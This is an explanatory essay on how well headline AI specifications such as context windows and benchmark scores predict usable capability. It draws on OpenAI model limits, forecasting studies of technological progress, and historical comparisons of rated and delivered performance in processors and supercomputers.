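# How well headline specification trends predict usable AI capability

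## Headline figures, usable capability and what a test of prediction needs

Companies sell AI language models, and journalists and analysts compare them, using a few *headline specifications*, which are single advertised or widely quoted figures for a model. The two most familiar are the amount of text a model accepts at once and its score on standard tests. Both have risen steeply since 2020, and forecasters often extrapolate these trends to predict what AI will be able to do in a year or two. Buyers and governments usually want to know about *usable capability*, which is what a model reliably achieves on the tasks people want done, measured separately from the headline figure. Testing whether headline specifications predict usable capability takes some care, partly because the headline figures are less simple than they look.

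### The basic terms

Language models read and write text in *tokens*. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka explains that a token may be a whole word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark or a space, depending on the software that splits the text. OpenAI's rule of thumb for English is that 100 tokens make about 75 words. Computer code and other languages usually need more tokens per word.

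The *context window* is the largest number of tokens a model accepts in one request. It has to hold the standing instructions, the conversation so far, attached documents, the new question and, for most models, the answer. In Raschka's example of a small window of 8,192 tokens, a developer who reserves 1,500 for the answer has 6,692 left for everything else. When a conversation outgrows the window, something has to be left out, and ChatGPT usually leaves out the oldest messages without warning the user.

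A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Agents' Last Exam, for instance, tests multi-step professional work. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it reported that the model scored 5.2 points higher on this benchmark than the previous model, at less than a third of the cost (Rojas 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

A benchmark score reflects both a model and its *harness*, the software that feeds the model input, gives it tools and keeps its records during a task. Changing the harness can change the score substantially. The software developer Simon Willison relays that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI with the benchmark's default harness and 99.9% with one OpenAI had built. OpenAI's harness preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. It also used *compaction*, which replaces earlier parts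 of a long session with a summary so that work can continue within the context window.

Harnesses also make the context window a less reliable guide to how long a job a model can handle. Compaction, which summarizes earlier work, lets a model continue a job far longer than its window, though OpenAI acknowledges that each summary can leave out details such as why an earlier fix failed. With GPT-6 Astra, the company added a feature to Codex, its coding tool, that lets the model keep notes from one window to the next and search earlier windows. The window stayed the same size, but users could presumably give the model longer jobs and reasonably expect it to finish them.

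The *frontier* is the best value of a figure that any model has reached up to a given date. It can rise or stay flat but never fall, so it produces a smoother chart than the figures for individual models. AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT Context Window and Token Limits by Plan (2026)* (2026) lists a context window of 1,047,576 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 400,000 for its successor GPT-5, and 1,050,000 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI's frontier is nearly flat across these three models, although a model-by-model chart would show a deep dip at GPT-5.

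### One specification, line by line

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 and presented it, in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, as the model for its customers' hardest projects. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a software directory's listing that draws on OpenAI's model pages, gives the limits:

- context window: 1,050,000 tokens
- maximum input: 922,000 tokens
- maximum output: 128,000 tokens
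- price per million tokens: $8 for input, $40 for output
- above 272,000 input tokens: double the input price and one and a half times the output price, for the whole request

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the specification page for the preceding model, lists the same limits and surcharge. That model cost more, at $10 and $40 plus another $10 for output.

The figure people quote is the context window of 1,050,000 tokens. At 75 words per 100 tokens, that is nearly 790,000 words, or about eight novels. Users can't send the model that much, because the window must also hold the reply. Setting aside 128,000 tokens for output leaves at most 922,000 for input, about 12% below the headline figure.

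Long requests also cost more per token. A request with exactly 272,000 input tokens costs about $2.18 for the input. One more token raises that to about $4.35, because the higher rate then applies to the whole input. A request that fills the window, with 922,000 tokens in and 128,000 out, costs about $22.43, compared with $12.50 at the advertised rates. OpenAI offers the full million tokens, but charges ordinary rates only for requests that use up to about a quarter of them.

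All this concerns the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model. Customers who reach a model through OpenAI's own products get other limits. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from earlier in 2026, shows how far these can spread:

| Where the customer uses GPT-5.6 Sol | Limit in tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|
| API | 1,050,000 in total | AI Toolbox |
| ChatGPT Pro, from $100 a month | 400,000 in total | AI Toolbox |
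| Codex, after an update of 18 July 2026 | 272,000 of input | Vaughan |
| ChatGPT Plus, $20 a month | 256,000 in total | AI Toolbox |

Paying developers complained of a "severe regression" when they found that Codex capped a million-token model at 272,000 tokens (Vaughan, 2026, *The Context Window Gap*). Vaughan sympathised with their frustration but thought the cap was sound engineering. OpenAI later opened the million-token window in Codex to people with ChatGPT accounts through a change on its own servers and a few settings on the user's side (Trilogy AI newsletter). Those customers' limit rose nearly fourfold while the model remained GPT-5.6 Sol.

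The same was true of GPT-5.5. Its API window was also 1,050,000 tokens, but OpenAI gave business and university customers of ChatGPT 128,000 or 196,000, depending on the mode. OpenAI's table of ChatGPT plans also lists the maximum input separately from the total window. On the free plan, the total window is 27,000 tokens, or around 20,000 words, while the maximum input is about 12 pages, or 6,000 words at 500 words a page.

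Every number so far is a nominal limit that somebody set, not a measurement of how well the model uses the input it accepts. Raschka distinguishes the maximum length a model is configured to accept, the lengths it was trained on, the length of an actual request, and the *effective context length*, which is the longest input at which the model still meets a stated accuracy on a stated task. The effective context length can only be found by testing the model on longer and longer inputs to see where its accuracy falls below that level.

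### Why forecasters use headline figures anyway

Headline figures are public and available early, so anyone building a dataset of models can record each model's context window on launch day. eWeek's story on the launch of GPT-5.2 gave the window in its title, *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding*. TrustList's listing for GPT-6.2 Astra included the window, the output limit and a full set of prices, but no performance figures.

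Headline figures are also roughly comparable across sources and companies. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model card from Amazon's cloud business, gives the same 1,050,000 and 128,000 tokens as OpenAI's own page, and a rival's context window is also measured in tokens. Companies cut text into tokens differently, but the resulting error is small next to the growth that forecasters care about. Usable capability has no such standard unit, and measuring it takes time and money. The two ARC-AGI runs that Willison relays cost $19,000 and $26,000, even though the benchmark was ready-made and scored automatically. A forecaster who wants ten years of data on fifty models has good reason to use the figures that exist, but their availability has no bearing on whether they predict anything.

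### Three questions that people run together

"Context windows predict capability" could mean at least three things.

One question is whether the headline figure's own trend will continue. For example, if the longest context window has doubled every year, will it double again? A forecaster can predict the figure exactly without learning anything about usable capability.

*At one date, do models with higher figures do more?* This is a shopper's question. It compares models on sale side by side.

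*Does usable capability grow over time as the headline figure grows, either at once or after a lag?* The *lag* is the time between the headline figure reaching a level and usable capability reaching the same level. Anyone who extends a headline trend to predict what AI will do assumes the answer is yes.

The answers can differ, as in this example of three invented companies that each release one model a year. A tester asks every model questions about legal contracts and records the longest contract on which it gets 90% of the questions right. Each cell gives the model's context window, then this usable length, both in tokens.

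| Company | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 / 40,000 | 200,000 / 40,000 | 400,000 / 40,000 |
| B | 200,000 / 50,000 | 400,000 / 50,000 | 800,000 / 50,000 |
| C | 400,000 / 60,000 | 800,000 / 60,000 | 1,600,000 / 60,000 |

The windows double every year, so the trend continues. In any given year, the model with the larger window also handles longer contracts, so a law firm that picks the largest window picks the best model. But over three years the windows quadruple while usable length stays the same. Perhaps company C has better engineers, who produce both larger windows and models that read better. Window size would then be a decent sign of who built the model, but enlarging the window would not help the model handle longer contracts.

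A lag complicates this. Suppose usable lengths start to double every year from year 4. Company C's usable length would then reach 480,000 in year 6, passing 400,000 five years after its window did. Data that stop at year 3 can't distinguish a long lag from no connection. Someone who defends a failed forecast by saying that capability will catch up may be right, but they need to say by when, because otherwise no result could count against the claim.

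Real models can share a headline figure but differ in usable capability. OpenAI sold GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Luna with the same 1,050,000-token context window but charged fifty times as much for Astra's input. Astra presumably offered customers something more, which the window size doesn't measure. Capability can also rise without a change in the headline figure. GPT-6.2 Astra gained 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam with the same window as its predecessor.

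### What a fair test needs

A test of prediction has to measure the outcome independently of the headline figure. If a model accepts a 900,000-token file without an error message, that confirms only that the context window can hold the file. Likewise, a higher benchmark score cannot show that the benchmark predicts useful work. Someone has to measure the work, preferably someone other than the seller. The 5.2-point gain, for example, was reported by OpenAI itself. The harness should stay the same across the comparison, or the tester should at least report it, because a change of harness moved one model's score by 37 points.

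The forecaster also has to fix the forecast before seeing the outcome. This means choosing the figure, the group of models, the task, the pass mark and the date, because any choice left open can be made later to fit the outcome. For example, between GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra, the context window in OpenAI's API grew by 0.2%, while the maximum output nearly quadrupled, from 32,768 tokens to 128,000. A forecaster who had predicted only that "context limits" would rise could claim success, and so could one who had predicted a plateau. A forecaster can sometimes avoid waiting years for an outcome by making a *hindcast*, which uses only the data available at some past date and is then checked against what happened next.

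Last, the forecast should be compared with a simple baseline, usually "no change". At the end of year 1, a forecaster who has seen windows double in earlier years correctly predicts that company C's window will be 1,600,000 tokens in year 3, while "no change" predicts 400,000, which is far too low. The same forecaster assumes that C's usable length will stay at 15% of its window and so predicts a usable length of 240,000. The true value is 60,000, so "no change" is exactly right and the trend forecast is too high by a factor of four. Without the baseline, readers could easily mistake the accurate window forecast for evidence about contracts.

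A forecast of no change can be hard to beat even for the headline figure. Applied to OpenAI's largest API context window in April 2025, it would have missed the November 2026 value by 2,424 tokens out of about a million. Where earlier measurements of usable capability exist, extending their trend without using the headline figure gives a forecast that is harder to beat. If that forecast is as accurate as one that uses the headline figure, the headline figure has added nothing.

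## Extending a trend and scoring it against the past

AI's record is too short to show how often trend forecasts come true. Other technologies have decades of yearly figures, and researchers have used them to run tens of thousands of hindcasts. Extending trends worked fairly well in these tests, as long as the forecasts included a realistic range of error. For series as short as most in AI, that range is very wide.

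### Six laws and 62 technologies

Most of the data come from the Performance Curve Database, which Béla Nagy and collaborators compiled at the Santa Fe Institute. It holds yearly costs or prices for products from transistors to beer, along with the quantities produced. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) uses the database to compare six proposed laws of progress across 62 technologies. The paper includes every series with at least ten unbroken years of cost and production data and a unit whose function stayed the same throughout. The longest series ran for 39 years.

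The best-known of the six laws generalizes an observation by Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, who noticed in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling at a regular pace. In its general form, *Moore's law* holds that the cost of a technology falls by the same percentage every year:

c(t) = B · e^(−rt)

Here c(t) is the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit in year t, B is a constant and r is the yearly rate of decline. At r = 0.1, the cost halves about every seven years.

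*Wright's law* goes back to Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft manufacture. It ties cost to experience, measured by x(t), the total number of units ever produced:

c(t) = B · x(t)^(−w)

Under Wright's law, cost falls by the same percentage each time cumulative production doubles. With an exponent of w = 0.33, each doubling cuts the cost by about 20%. If an industry stopped production for a year, Moore's law would still predict the usual fall in cost, but Wright's law would predict none.

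The other four candidates are variations. Goddard's law uses annual production, on the theory that larger factories make each unit at lower cost. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen combine annual and cumulative production, and Nordhaus combines cumulative production with time. The fourth candidate is Wright's law with a one-year delay.

For each technology, Nagy and colleagues picked a year, fitted each law to the data before it, and predicted the cost in every later year on record. Then they moved to the next year and did it again. They scored each forecast by the difference between the logarithms of the actual and predicted costs, so predicting twice the actual cost counts as the same size of error as predicting half of it.

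Nordhaus's law was ruled out early. It fitted past data well but made large, erratic errors on data it had not been fitted to, as formulas with too many adjustable parameters usually do. The other five laws produced 37,745 forecast errors in total. Wright's law performed best, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's law did worse at short *forecast horizons* (the time between the last data point used and the date being forecast), while the Sinclair law and, to a lesser extent, Moore's law did worse at long ones. These differences were small, and the choice of technology mattered about ten times as much as the choice of law. Beer and aluminium were among the easiest technologies to predict.

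Nagy and colleagues report that the square root of the logarithmic error rises by about 2.5 percentage points a year, which is easy to misread as forecasts getting 2.5% worse each year. Converted back to ordinary costs, using middle values for the five laws, the typical error is about 10% one year ahead, a factor of 1.5 ten years ahead and a factor of 3 twenty years ahead. A forecast that is off by a factor of 3 is pretty good if the technology's cost has fallen a hundredfold in that time, but useless if the cost has only halved.

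### From a trend line to a random walk

The hindcasts above start from a fitted line, which is a problem when the latest figure is far from it. Solar costs had risen for a few years before Nagy and colleagues made their solar forecast, so the forecast began with an abrupt one-year drop back to the trend.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, start from the last data point instead. They treat the logarithm of cost, y, as a *random walk with drift*:

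y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

In a random walk with drift, each year's value is last year's value plus a constant drift μ and a random shock n. The shocks average zero and have a standard deviation of K, which measures how noisy the technology is from year to year. An unlucky year shifts all later values, which it would not do under a trend line, so the forecaster should continue from the technology's current value.

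To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond average the last m yearly changes and add that average τ times to the latest value. The average is simply

μ̂ = [y(t) − y(t−m)] / m

and everything between the first and last values cancels out. Two points determine the slope, however many lie between them.

The forecast can then go wrong in two ways. New shocks will arrive, one a year, each with variance K², and over τ years they add up to K²τ. The estimated slope is also a bit off. As an average of m noisy changes, it has variance K²/m, and the forecaster applies the same mistaken slope for τ years, which multiplies the variance by τ². Past and future shocks are independent in this model, so the two parts add:

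variance of the forecast error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

This is exact if the forecaster knows K. Usually K must be estimated from the same m changes as the slope, which multiplies the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated K², by (m−1)/(m−3). This factor is 2 at m = 5. At m = 3 or below, the expected squared error is infinite, because a few similar changes in a row can make a noisy technology look almost perfectly smooth.

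Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on the Santa Fe data with a few additions, all charted in Our World in Data's *The cost of 66 different technologies over time*. They dropped 13 technologies without statistically significant improvement, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, and kept 53. For each, they used six years of data at a time (m = 5) and made every possible forecast up to 20 years ahead, 6,391 in all. A sensible forecaster would use more than six years of data, but using only six left more years to test against.

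The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large at every horizon. The likely reason is that shocks come in runs. If costs fall unusually fast one year, they tend to fall fast the next year too, partly because each yearly figure is an average over twelve months. Shocks that push in the same direction don't cancel out. Farmer and Lafond therefore let a fraction θ of each shock carry over into the following year, which changes the variance to

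K²/(1+θ²) × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m−1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)]

With θ = 0, this is the earlier formula. With θ = 0.63, it matched the observed errors at nearly all horizons. This match is weaker evidence than it seems because they chose 0.63 to produce it, although that one value did have to fit twenty horizons at once. When they estimated θ separately for each technology, the average was only 0.25, which their tests rejected. They suspect that θ differs between technologies and that the series are too short to tell. It seems best to treat 0.63 as an empirical safety margin.

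Using older data also made the forecasts more accurate. As Farmer and Lafond raised m from 4 to 16, fitting each trend to more years of data, the errors shrank roughly as they would if each technology had one constant rate of progress. At long horizons, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, but up to 11 years ahead the bias was too small to distinguish from chance.

### What a short record does to a forecast

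Suppose a performance measure has been growing with a drift of 0.3 a year, or about 35% annually, and K is 0.15. Over five years, the expected rise in its natural logarithm is 5 × 0.3 = 1.5, which is a 4.5-fold gain.

With 15 past yearly changes, the variance of the error is 0.15² × (5 + 25/15) = 0.15. The standard deviation is 0.39, so about two in three outcomes should fall between a 3.0-fold and a 6.6-fold gain. With only two past changes, the variance is 0.15² × (5 + 25/2) = 0.39, and the one-standard-deviation range widens to between 2.4-fold and 8.4-fold. The central forecast is a 4.5-fold gain in both cases, so a chart showing only the central line would look the same.

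Even these ranges are probably too narrow. K = 0.15 is low for something that improves so quickly, since Farmer and Lafond found that faster technologies are also noisier. Their fitted line puts K at about 0.25 for a drift of 0.3. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) lists the same pattern, noise in proportion to the rate of improvement, among the known regularities of technological change. Adding the allowance for runs of shocks widens the ranges again:

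| Assumptions | Range with 15 past changes | Range with 2 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| K = 0.15, independent shocks | 3.0 to 6.6 | 2.4 to 8.4 |
| K = 0.15, θ = 0.63 | 2.7 to 7.4 | 2.1 to 9.4 |
| K = 0.25, independent shocks | 2.4 to 8.5 | 1.6 to 12.8 |
| K = 0.25, θ = 0.63 | 1.9 to 10.4 | 1.3 to 15.4 |

In the bottom right cell, the top of the range is about twelve times the bottom. The value has roughly a one-in-six chance of falling below 1.3, which would mean that a measure growing by 35% a year had nearly stopped growing.

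Many AI series, including the research group Epoch AI's trend in context windows, cover only a few years. For such series, most of the forecast error comes from uncertainty about the slope. In the first row of the table, this uncertainty makes up 25% of the variance with 15 past changes and 71% with two. It becomes the larger source of error when the forecast covers a longer period than the data (τ > m).

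Two years of AI releases might include fifty models, but if the frontier moves like a random walk, the extra points don't improve the slope estimate, which depends only on the first and last values. With 24 monthly changes instead of two yearly ones, each change has a variance of K²/12 and the horizon is 60 months, so the formula gives K²/12 × (60 + 3,600/24) = 17.5K². The yearly figures gave the same result, (5 + 25/2)K². An ordinary regression through the same monthly points would give a much smaller uncertainty, because it treats each point's distance from the line as independent of the others.

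The extra points help with estimating K, which a forecaster can hardly do from two yearly changes. But frontier figures often stay flat between jumps. A forecaster who estimated K from OpenAI's API context window, which has been nearly flat since April 2025, would conclude that context windows hardly vary and would draw far too narrow a range around the forecast.

A short series can still be useful. The formula also shows when a trend forecast should beat the baseline of "no change". Future shocks affect both forecasts equally. The no-change forecast misses the whole drift, while the trend forecast misses only the error in the estimated slope, so the trend forecast is more accurate on average when m is greater than (K/μ)². Primary aluminium became about 2% cheaper a year with K = 0.08, so a forecaster would have needed more than 16 years of data for the trend to be worth using. For solar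 modules, with a 10% annual decline and K = 0.15, three years were enough. For transistors, which became cheaper at a rate of 0.50 a year with K = 0.24, one yearly change was enough. AI figures that double every year have a drift of 0.69 and easily meet this condition, as long as the drift persists. Two or three years of fast growth are therefore decent evidence that a figure will keep rising, but they don't reliably show whether it will rise threefold or tenfold.

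Forecasts based on long records are also uncertain. Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly price changes to forecast the price of solar modules from 2013. They expected prices to keep falling by about 10% a year, but still gave a roughly 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

### Whether it helps to know the driver

Using context windows to predict usable capability is closer to Wright's law than to Moore's, because it treats one growing quantity as the driver of another. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) tested how much such a driver adds to a forecast.

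They used 51 of the technologies that Farmer and Lafond had studied and rewrote Wright's law so that each year's change in cost depended on that year's change in cumulative production. The Moore's law forecasts used only past costs, while the Wright's law forecasts also used the true future path of production. Even with this advantage, Wright's law was only slightly more accurate. When one forecast was badly wrong, the other was usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

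The explanation is a piece of algebra that Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. If cost falls exponentially at rate r and cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g, then eliminating time from the two equations gives Wright's law, with w = r/g. For solar modules, r was 0.121 and g was 0.318, which gives w = 0.38, the value Lafond and colleagues measured directly. Production grew roughly exponentially for almost every technology in the database, and cumulative production grew even more smoothly because a running total evens out good and bad years. Knowing the path of cumulative production therefore gives a forecaster little more information than knowing the date.

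The same algebra applies to AI, with a headline specification in place of production and usable capability in place of cost. If both have grown exponentially, plotting one against the other on logarithmic scales will give a straight line whether or not the headline figure affects capability. A high correlation between the two trends is therefore very weak evidence that one predicts the other.

Irregular growth would help. Lafond and colleagues show mathematically that Wright's law beats Moore's when the growth of production fluctuates a lot, because the fluctuations reveal how cost responds. Nagy and colleagues say that telling the two laws apart would take examples in which production did not grow exponentially, and their database had too few. By this reasoning, a period when context windows stall, or jump tenfold in a month, is more useful to a tester than several years of steady doubling.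 If usable length keeps growing while the window stalls, the window probably wasn't driving it.

A driver can also have very different effects in different technologies. Cumulative production of wind turbines grew a little faster than that of solar modules, at 0.357 a year, but their cost fell by only 0.038 a year. Each doubling of production went with a 23% fall in cost for solar modules and a 5% fall for wind turbines. Working out the wind figure required data on wind turbine costs, because neither the solar figure nor the growth of wind production would have been enough.

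Lafond and colleagues also warn that the direction of cause is uncertain. Experience may make products cheaper, but cheaper products also sell more, which raises production. Outside a hindcast, the forecaster must also predict the future path of the driver, and any error in that prediction carries into the final forecast. Their own solar forecast assumed that cumulative production would keep growing at 32% a year in logarithmic terms, while most published projections at the time expected a slowdown.

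### Rates for performance itself

Unit cost is a narrow measure of progress. Christopher Magee's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has instead collected data on how well technologies perform. In *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, Benson and Magee (2015) construct a *functional performance metric* for each field, which measures the technology's function and includes the factors buyers care about. They then gather values of the metric over time and fit an exponential curve, whose growth constant is the improvement rate.

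Barry, Triulzi and Magee (2017), in *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn*, list the rates for 28 fields, which the group derived from 71 metrics. Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*, give the metric behind each rate and the number of observations. A selection shows the spread:

| Field | Metric | Rate per year | Doubling time | Observations |
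|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors | power per kilogram | 0.031 | 22 years | 11 |
| Batteries | energy per kilogram | 0.070 | 10 years | 13 |
| Solar power | watts per dollar | 0.095 | 7 years | 35 |
| Genome sequencing | base pairs per dollar | 0.293 | 2.4 years | 7 |
| Processors | transistors per chip | 0.363 | 1.9 years | 12 |
| MRI scanners | resolution per second per dollar | 0.475 | 1.5 years | 6 |
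| Optical data transmission | bandwidth × distance per dollar | 0.651 | 1.1 years | 13 |

Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014) reported in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* that performance in all 28 fields fits an exponential in time well. When they replaced time with inventive effort, measured by patent counts, the fit was as good in fewer than half of the fields. So steady percentage growth describes performance, not only cost, and it seems to do so even where effort has not grown steadily.

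These are fits to past data, though, and a good fit is much easier to get than a good forecast, as Nordhaus's law showed. Triulzi and Magee explain that the group estimated rates only from record-breaking values. A series of records can only go up, and almost any smooth rising curve will run close to six or seven rising points. The fitted lines explain between 73% and 99% of the variation in the logarithm of performance, but that result would be more persuasive if the group had fitted the first half of each series and predicted the second.

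The corn study is closer to the kind of test this subject needs because it checks an easily available indicator against results in the field. Barry and colleagues used patent statistics to predict how fast corn yields were improving, then compared the prediction with field trials in US states. Patents filed before 2008 gave a rate of 1.5% a year, which agreed with the trials. The prediction no longer agreed when they included later patents, which they attribute to a change in patenting practice that began in 2008. A forecaster who relied on patents alone would have had no warning that the indicator had become less reliable.

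### What the historical data leave out

Almost all the hindcasts test whether a figure, such as the price of aluminium or memory chips, continued along its earlier path, not whether it tracked what users got. The AI equivalent is testing whether context windows will keep growing. The cost data barely allow a test of what users got, because cost per unit contains little information about the unit's quality. Farmer and Lafond give the example of television sets, whose quality improved enormously while the database still counted each set as one unit. The solar series counts peak watts, a module's rated output in full sunlight, which is more than a roof in Hamburg delivers.

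The choice of technologies also makes trend forecasts look more accurate than they are. The 2013 comparison included only products with at least ten years of continuous cost and production records, so it omits any that failed sooner. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge a strong sample bias, because the database draws on examples that other researchers had already published to illustrate experience curves. Farmer and Lafond introduced some hindsight when they removed 13 technologies, because they used each complete series to decide which technologies were improving. A forecaster partway through a series could not have done that. Early forecasts that nuclear electricity would get cheaper would have been badly wrong, but they are not among the 6,391.

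The technologies in the sample are also mostly unlike AI. Of the 53, 39 are chemicals and metals, and many of the chemical series come from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book. Only five improved by 0.3 or more a year: transistors, memory chips, hard drives, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. These are the closest comparisons for AI's fast-growing figures, and five cases provide little evidence about how rapid trends end. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) note that researchers have rarely, if ever, measured software performance over the long term, and that the fields with measured rates account for less than 15% of US patents.

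Trends also break, either by stalling or by speeding up. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) examines eleven long series and finds 18 plateaus and 23 periods of progress, which lasted from 5 to 78 years and 20 on average. The series show that a technology can improve for decades and then stall, but AI Impacts was looking for examples of stopping and identified the plateaus by eye, so these counts don't give the odds that a given trend will stop. Computing, by contrast, has improved faster than any single exponential over long periods, which led Nagy and colleagues to suspect that Moore's law holds well only over short spans.

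Farmer and Lafond did not model breaks, but their data contain several, and the measured errors include those from forecasts that spanned a break. Their ranges therefore already allow for breaks occurring as often as they did for aluminium, polyester and the other technologies in the data. A forecaster with a specific reason to expect a break, such as a company deciding that a million tokens is enough, has to widen the range further by judgment.

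## Rated and delivered performance in earlier technologies

Some older technologies have both a *rated* performance quoted by the maker and a *delivered* performance measured by running real programs or pricing the finished system. These are the closest historical equivalents of a headline specification and usable capability, and comparing them over time shows whether delivered performance kept up with rated performance.

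### The constant-ratio condition

Let R be rated performance, D delivered performance and s the ratio D/R. Since D = s × R, growth between two dates is

D₂/D₁ = (s₂/s₁) × (R₂/R₁)

If the ratio is constant, s₂/s₁ equals 1 and delivered performance grows exactly as fast as rated performance, whatever the size of the ratio. A machine's rating predicts growth in delivered performance equally well whether the machine always delivers 1% of its rating or 90%.

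Suppose instead that the ratio of delivered to rated performance halves every two years while rated performance doubles every year. Over two years, the rating quadruples and the ratio halves, so delivered performance only doubles. After ten years, the rating has risen 1,024-fold and delivered performance 32-fold, so a forecast that assumed a constant ratio is too high by a factor of 32. In the earlier example of three invented AI companies, the ratio halved every year, which completely cancelled the growth of the windows.

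A forecaster can correct for a steady drift by measuring it and subtracting it from the growth rate. But that takes at least two measurements of delivered performance at different dates.

### Processors: clock frequency and program speed

A processor works in steps, and its *clock frequency* is the number of steps per second. Manufacturers measure program speed separately, by timing sets of real programs that the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) publishes, including a C compiler and a file compressor. The overall score averages the results, each measured relative to a reference machine.

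In the 1990s, clock frequency was a decent guide to processor performance, though it understated its growth. *An In-Depth Look at Computer Performance Growth* (Ekman, Warg and Nilsson, 2004) found that SPEC performance grew by 41% a year between 1996 and 2004, while clock frequency grew by about 29%. Performance per clock cycle therefore rose by about 9% a year and nearly doubled over the period.

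Then clocks stopped getting faster. Wang, Furman and colleagues (2024), in *A Detailed Historical and Statistical Analysis of the Influence of Hardware Artifacts*, give the average frequency of the machines tested on each generation of SPEC programs. It was 319 MHz for the 1995 set, 2,220 for the 2000 set, 2,519 for the 2006 set and 2,571 for the 2017 set. Programs kept getting faster anyway. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012), an analysis of 5,052 SPEC results, lists typical mainstream chips, and dividing each score by the clock frequency gives the last column:

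| Chip | Available | Clock (MHz) | Adjusted SPEC score | Score per GHz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium 4 | February 2004 | 3,200 | 8.1 | 2.5 |
| Core 2 Duo E6300 | July 2006 | 1,867 | 11.4 | 6.1 |
| Core i3-540 | July 2010 | 3,067 | 24.3 | 7.9 |
| Pentium G850 | June 2011 | 2,900 | 31.7 | 10.9 |

The 2006 chip was 41% faster than the 2004 one with a clock 42% slower. By 2011 the ratio had more than quadrupled.

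Transistors kept getting faster, but the clock-speed trend ended largely because designers changed how they used them in order to save power. *CPU DB*, by Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, describes a Stanford database of 790 processors and explains that designers had raised frequencies partly by dividing the work into more, shorter stages, from two in Intel's 80386 to more than 30 in a late Pentium 4. If frequencies had risen only as fast as transistor speeds, chips would have been running at about 500 MHz. Very short stages wasted energy, so designers went back to doing more work in each stage and later put several processor cores on each chip.

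Growth in program speed did slow, though. The 2012 analysis found a 28-fold gain between 1996 and 2004 and a 4.6-fold gain in the next eight years, along a trend line drawn by eye. (The 28-fold gain implies growth of 52% a year, well above the estimate by Ekman and colleagues but close to the one in the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011).) The stall in clock speeds in 2004 was a useful warning of this slowdown but a poor guide to its size. A forecast of no further gain would have been too low by a factor of 4.6, while one that ignored the stall and extended the SPEC trend would have been too high by a factor of 6.

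Forecasts of clock frequency were far too high. The semiconductor industry's 2001 roadmap, presented in *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002), listed 4.0 GHz for 2004, 11.5 GHz for 2010 and 28.8 GHz for 2016. *Clocking Multi-GHz Systems*, written when the fastest chips ran slightly above 3 GHz, forecast 10 GHz within five years. The roadmap was partly a list of requirements for suppliers, and Kahng's slides acknowledge the tension between "requirement" and "prediction". They also warn that frequency could no longer double with each generation of chips. Such caveats are easily lost when the figures are reused. *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, a chart by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, takes all its points from 2001 to 2016 from the roadmap's 2002 update, according to its source note, so most of them were planned speeds.

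The roadmap would have forecast program speed quite well, even though it was wrong about frequency. It projected a 2.9-fold rise in frequency from 2004 to 2010, and the mainstream SPEC score in the table rose 3.0-fold. Frequency actually fell slightly, but the score per GHz tripled, so the two errors cancelled. A check of program speed alone would have missed both errors, which is a good reason to check the headline figure and the ratio separately.

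Engineers who reasoned from the physics made better forecasts than those who extrapolated past trends. In 2000, *Clock Rate versus IPC*, by Agarwal, Hrishikesh and colleagues, argued that slower gains in clock rates and the poor scaling of wires would limit the performance growth of conventional designs.

Clock frequency is now also a weak guide to performance for shoppers. Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025) fitted a model to 9,161 results on SPEC's 2017 programs. Raising the clock from 1.7 GHz to 4.7 GHz, the slowest and fastest speeds in the data, increased the score by only about 22% when processor family and memory speed were held fixed. A similar proportional increase in memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data, doubled the score.

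The SPEC scores are also imperfect measurements of delivered performance. One program in the 2006 set, libquantum, spends most of its time in a single loop, which compiler writers learned to optimize. Danowitz and colleagues report that libquantum's score rose 18-fold on unchanged hardware. The overall score is a geometric mean of 12 programs' scores, so this increase alone would raise it by 27%. SPEC left libquantum out of the next set.

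### Supercomputers: Linpack and HPCG

The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by their speed on Linpack, a benchmark that solves a huge system of equations in which nearly every unknown appears in every equation. The record speed has grown very regularly. According to *The HPL Benchmark* (Dongarra, 2016), it rose from 14 million calculations per second in the late 1970s to 93 quadrillion (93 petaflops) in 2016, doubling about every 14 months.

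Most physical simulations involve sparser equations, where each unknown depends only on its neighbours. The machine does little arithmetic on each number it fetches and spends much of its time waiting for memory and other parts of the system. The High-Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG) benchmark imitates this kind of work. *HPCG Update* (Dongarra, Heroux and Luszczek, 2016) describes Linpack and HPCG as "bookends", with real applications somewhere between them.

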